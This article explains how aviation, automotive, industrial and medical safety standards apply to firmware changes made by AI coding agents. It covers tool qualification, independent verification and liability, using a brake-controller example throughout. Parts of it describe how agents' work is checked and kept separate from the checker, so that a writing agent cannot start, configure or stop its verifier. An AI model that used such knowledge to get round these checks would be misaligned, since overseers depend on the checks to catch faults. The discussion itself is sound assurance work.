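Whoever releases firmware usually has to justify the release under a safety standard. IEC 61508 covers industrial control equipment, ISO 26262 covers cars, DO-178C covers aircraft software and IEC 62304 covers medical device software. All four predate coding agents, so an agent's change has to meet the same requirements as any other.

### Six duties for one change

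The wheel-speed checks that an agent added to the brake controller illustrate these duties. The checks reject impossible readings, but they took 1 ms, which made the fault monitor finish after 19 ms, 4 ms past its deadline.

The team should catch this during impact analysis, before anyone tests the change. They list every function, requirement and test that the change could affect. The list includes the monitor because it shares a processor with the wheel-speed code. If the agent then shortens the checks to 0.25 ms, the response-time equation gives 11.75 ms for the monitor, which meets the deadline.

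The team must also trace the new code to a requirement. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, explains that under DO-178C, code without a requirement counts against certification even if it works correctly. If no requirement covers impossible readings, an engineer has to delete the checks or write a requirement for them. To write it, the engineer has to decide which speeds are impossible and what the controller does after it rejects a reading, both of which the agent had guessed.

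Verification becomes more demanding as the risk rises. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 26 for software whose failure would have minor effects. For the most critical software, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. If the new code rejects a speed that is negative or above a maximum, this takes three tests: a normal speed, a negative one and one that is too high. These tests don't measure time, so the team also needs an upper limit on how long the speed checks can take.

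Independence means that someone other than the author does certain checks. DO-178C requires it for 30 of the 71 objectives at Level A, the highest level, and for two of the 26 at Level D. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) tested ways to make checks of an AI agent's work independent. Their agent wrote correct programs for online services, but its own tests missed some of the 46 faults they planted. A checking agent that started in a fresh conversation found more of the faults, although it occasionally rejected correct behaviour. Using another company's model for the check did not increase the number found.

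Sion and April also argue that the agent that writes the code should not be able to start, configure or stop the checker. Firmware projects can easily meet this condition by running the checks on a build server.

Configuration control records which code, compiler, calibration data and test results belong to a release, and prevents changes to an approved version without a new approval. For an agent's change, also recording the model version and instructions would help engineers find related changes if it proves faulty.

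Finally, the team has to explain why the evidence shows that the product is safe enough. For the brake controller, the team might state that the monitor always finishes within 15 ms and cite the response-time calculation. The old result of 10 ms no longer supports that statement, but the new result of 11.75 ms does if 0.25 ms is a sound bound.

### Where the standards differ

| | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 | DO-178C | IEC 62304 |
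|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels, from least to most critical | SIL 1 to 4 | ASIL A to D | E to A | A to C |
| Independence at the top level | A separate organisation assesses safety | People outside the responsible department review key evidence | Someone other than the developer carries out 30 objectives | No general rule that a separate person must verify the code |
| Explanation of safety | Functional safety assessment | Safety case | Summary for the certification authority | Risk management file, kept under ISO 14971 |
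| Development tools | Three classes, by their effect on the code | Tool confidence levels | Qualification under DO-330 | No qualification levels |

The letter A marks the most critical software in aircraft but the least critical in medical devices, so a supplier to both industries cannot use one industry's rating in the other.

These differences affect how far an agent's change can get through development before another person has to look at it. A medical device company could comply with IEC 62304 even if the engineer who prompted the agent also verified the result, but for the most critical aircraft software, that engineer could not do all the required checks alone.

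### Tool qualification

Engineers can trust a compiler's output without reading it if they have enough evidence about the compiler. In aviation, they get this evidence through tool qualification. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains that a team must qualify a tool under DO-330 if it intends to rely on the tool's output without full manual verification.

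DO-330 has five qualification levels, and TQL-1 is the most demanding. The level depends on the software and on what a faulty tool could do:

| What a faulty tool could do | Most critical software (level A) | Level D software |
|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the product | TQL-1 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when the team uses its result to skip other work | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, when the team skips no other work | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

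An agent that writes brake code belongs in the top row. An agent that reviews code belongs in the bottom row if its approval replaces only the review. It belongs in the middle row if the team also uses its approval to skip other work, such as some tests.

ISO 26262 reaches a similar result by a different method. The team asks whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error into the product or prevent one from being detected. If it could, the team rates its confidence that other steps would prevent or catch the error. High confidence puts the tool at tool confidence level 1, which needs no qualification. Medium confidence puts it at level 2, and low confidence at level 3. The team can qualify a tool at level 2 or 3 through its record of past use, an assessment of the maker's development process, tests of the tool itself, or evidence that the maker followed a safety standard.

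### Why a language model is hard to qualify

Tool qualification starts with a description of what the tool must do. For a compiler, the programming language's definition provides most of that description. A coding agent accepts any request in ordinary language, and many programs could be acceptable answers. The same request can also produce different code each time, so a successful test does not show that the next run will succeed.

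At the more demanding levels, DO-330 also requires evidence about how the tool was developed. The makers of a conventional code generator can trace its requirements to lines of code. But a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training, and nobody can trace a requirement such as "never change a calibration parameter" to particular numbers.

Updates are another problem. According to Zietsman, DO-330 lets a team reuse a tool's qualification if the tool, its requirements and its environment are unchanged. If only the environment changes, the team has to show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool changes, the team must requalify it, using an impact analysis to decide which evidence still holds. Leading models now have successors within months, and the software around them changes even more often. A company could freeze one version of an open-weight model on its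 own servers, but this would solve only the problem of updates.

### When qualification is unnecessary

A team can still use an agent without qualifying it if the team verifies everything the agent produces. EASA (2026), the EU's aviation regulator, said in a September discussion paper for aviation authorities that tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" may not need qualification. If a team relies on an output without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

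The word "fully" makes the requirement hard to satisfy. Unit tests of the wheel-speed code do not show whether the monitor meets its deadline, so a team following ISO 26262 could not claim high confidence of catching a timing error with those tests alone. The team would have to add the response-time calculation, and a suitable check for every other kind of system constraint that the agent's change could break.

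If a second agent verifies the change and its approval lets the team skip a check, the team needs evidence that this agent does not miss errors. A conventional response-time calculator or proof checker is much easier to qualify because its task is narrow and has a defined right answer.

### What regulators and standards bodies have said

EASA's paper is the clearest recent statement from a regulator on AI tools, but it is not binding. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate line of work from EASA's rulemaking on AI trustworthiness.

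The 2025 edition of MISRA C applies the same rules to code from language models as to human-written code, according to *How MISRA C 2025 Is Tackling AI & Rust Challenges* (Rozenau, 2025), a blog post from a company that sells checking tools. Relaxed rules can apply to code from automatic code generators, but MISRA (2025) defines these generators as tools that translate a model, such as a diagram of a control system, into source code. For this kind of code, ISO 26262 also requires tests that run the model and the generated code on the same inputs and compare the results. An agent's code cannot be tested this way against the written request it came from, because the request cannot be run.

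The MISRA C coding rules belong inside a documented process that meets a standard such as ISO 26262 or DO-178C. In *MISRA*, Banks (2025), who chairs the group behind the rules, calls it a myth that they are all a team needs.

A draft international standard, ISO 22440, may soon give more specific advice. Its Appendix C covers the classification and qualification of AI tools, according to *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026), slides from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems. ISO is also preparing a third edition of ISO 26262, but until it appears, car makers have to apply the tool rules of the 2018 edition.

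The FAA's general approach, set out in a 2024 roadmap, is to use existing aviation safety requirements and treat AI as a tool. In June 2026 it proposed new certification rules for large aircraft, and the comment period ended on 25 August. The proposal does not name AI-assisted design. *BWB and AI* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy JDA Solutions, argues that the phrase "novel design methods" covers it, but that reading has no official standing.

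In September 2025, the FDA finalised guidance on software that manufacturers use in production and quality systems. It recommends checks in proportion to risk but sets no specific rules for agents that write device firmware. Manufacturers must still re-establish a device's validation after any software change.

Most of the new texts on AI and safety cover AI that operates inside a product, such as a model that recognises runways. They do not cover conventional firmware that an agent wrote:

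| Text | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Trustworthiness of AI in aviation | Proposed in November 2025 |
| EASA's Concept Paper, Issue 03 | Guidance on more AI techniques and on advanced automation | Proposed in June 2026, with comments due by 12 August |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Machine-learning components in aircraft | Draft, with publication planned for the end of 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published in 2024 |
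| FDA guidance on AI-enabled device functions | AI in medical devices | Draft published in January 2025 |

EASA describes Issue 03 as the last concept paper under its current plan, so binding rules would have to come from its separate rulemaking. Even NPA 2025-07 leaves generative AI for a later extension, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

### Is the process neutral about the author?

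A safety manager might argue that changes written by AI need no special treatment, because the standards apply to the requirements, the code and the tests. On this view, if a brake controller meets its deadlines and every line of its code traces to a requirement, it should not matter who wrote the code. People also make mistakes, and the process exists because an author's assurance that the code is correct is not enough.

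This argument works well for checks that compare the finished code with a complete requirement. For example, the response-time equation gives 19 ms for the original edit whether a person or an agent wrote it.

The process is weaker where it depends on what the author knows. An engineer may remember that the monitor is short of time and include it in the impact analysis, but an agent has to find that fact written down. It also becomes unclear who counts as independent. DO-178C calls for a check by someone other than the developer, or by an equivalent tool. If an engineer prompts an agent and reviews the result, the engineer might count as the developer or as the independent checker. If the team counts the engineer as the checker, only one person has to understand the change instead of two.

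The standards also set no limit on how many changes a reviewer may approve in a day, because the time it took to write code used to limit the number. Sion and April conclude that people can no longer read every line, and should instead approve a list of what the team must demonstrate before release. The list grows with the number of requirements rather than the amount of code. But it can only include constraints that someone has written down, so it doesn't address the main weakness of agents' changes, which is that they can break unwritten ones.

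The deepest objection is that the evidence for the standards comes from code written by people. Testing cannot show that software fails less than once in a billion hours, so the standards rely on methods that have worked in past projects, and those methods suit human errors. Agents may make different errors, and the methods may not catch enough of them even if the team follows every step. Agents' good scores on AUMOVIO's rule checks, for example, did not show that their code worked.

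No published study has compared how many faults from agents and from engineers survive a full safety process. Until one does, a team can reasonably treat the process as equally reliable for both when it checks a constraint directly. For other constraints, the team needs additional evidence, such as a written record of what engineers previously knew but didn't write down.

### A framework for deciding what AI may do

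Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, offers a way to make that distinction for each piece of work. The framework, published in October, divides a project into small units and assigns each one an arrangement. The last column below applies it to the brake controller:

| Arrangement | When it applies | What AI may do | Brake controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic gate | A reliable check against an approved specification exists | Produce the work, which the team uses only if it passes | Code that must meet a formal contract |
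| Statistical gate | Engineers can check a representative sample but not every case | Produce work, which the team uses only if it scores above a tested threshold | Summaries of routine test logs |
| Human acceptance | Neither gate is available | Write a draft for an authorised person to accept or reject | The requirement for impossible readings |
| Human decision | AI may advise but not produce the final result | Provide advice, labelled as such | Whether the monitor has enough time to spare |
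| Existing tool | A validated tool does the job and AI would add no value | Nothing | Calculating response times |
| No AI | AI cannot help or has no permission to | Nothing | Signing the release |

AI may take part only once the team has the evidence for the arrangement it will use. The evidence for the automatic gate includes evidence that the check works, and the evidence for human acceptance includes a named person with the authority to decide. Each unit also needs a plan for rejected work, such as another attempt or an engineer taking over.

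The statistical gate shows how much checking some of this evidence can require. If engineers find no errors in 299 independent outputs that passed a fixed gate, they can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such outputs are wrong. To lower that limit to 0.1%, they need 2,995 outputs without an error. The result applies to one version of the model, so engineers have to repeat the test after a significant update.

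Tan tested the framework on a structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, divided into 17 units of work. Only one unit used an automatic gate. For that unit, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program that generated the part's geometry, which passed all 23 checks on the first attempt. Existing tools handled six units. People accepted or rejected AI drafts in four, and made the decisions with AI advice in the other six.

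The most useful result came from the stress calculation. The highest stress that counted was 246.5 megapascals, well below the limit of 469, but it had been only 182.6 before the calculation used a finer grid. The difference was 25.9% of the new figure, and the rules set beforehand allowed only 5%, so the part did not pass automatically and the question went to a person. The approved specification had excluded a known trouble spot at one end of the part, but nobody had foreseen the unstable stress that appeared at the other end.

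Tan also calculates when an automatic gate improves on the existing process. If the check never accepts work that breaks the specification, and people handle the rejected work as well as before, the change in the share of correct results is

gain = P × (q − g)

*P* is the share of tasks in which the AI's work passes the gate. *q* is the share of those tasks that the existing process would have got wrong, and *g* is the share in which the AI's work meets the specification but not the real requirement. Suppose 80% of an agent's changes pass, and engineers would have made errors in 5% of those tasks. If the specification misses a real fault in 2% of them, the gain is 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.02), or 2.4 percentage points. If it misses one in 6%, results worsen by 0.8 points, even though the gate works perfectly.

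Tan designed, ran and judged the only test of the framework, which did not involve firmware. The test shows that a team can apply the framework, but not that using it makes a product safer.

### Who answers for a faulty change

An AI agent is not a legal person, so responsibility stays with people and companies. The company's records should identify who accepted the change and on what evidence. The manufacturer is usually legally responsible for the product, and MISRA warns that complying with its guidelines or any other standard does not in itself give immunity from legal obligations.

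In the EU, Directive 2024/2853 sets new product liability rules for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the previous rules, although a substantial modification may bring one under the new rules. The directive explicitly treats software as a product, whether it comes inside a device or separately. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

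Under the directive, an injured person has to prove the harm, the defect and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. If an agent's edit makes a brake monitor miss its deadline and someone gets hurt, the manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that it reviewed the edit carefully. It also remains liable for defects that arise after the sale from software updates within its control, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.

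Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to do so. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states can limit this defence. The defence would be hard to use for the brake monitor, because engineers could have found the missed deadline with an equation from 1993.

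A supplier that provides defective firmware as a component can be liable alongside the manufacturer. An injured person would probably find it harder to claim under the directive against the company behind the coding agent, because its model helped write the firmware but is not part of the product. The manufacturer might try to recover its costs from the AI company, but that would depend on their contract and on national law.
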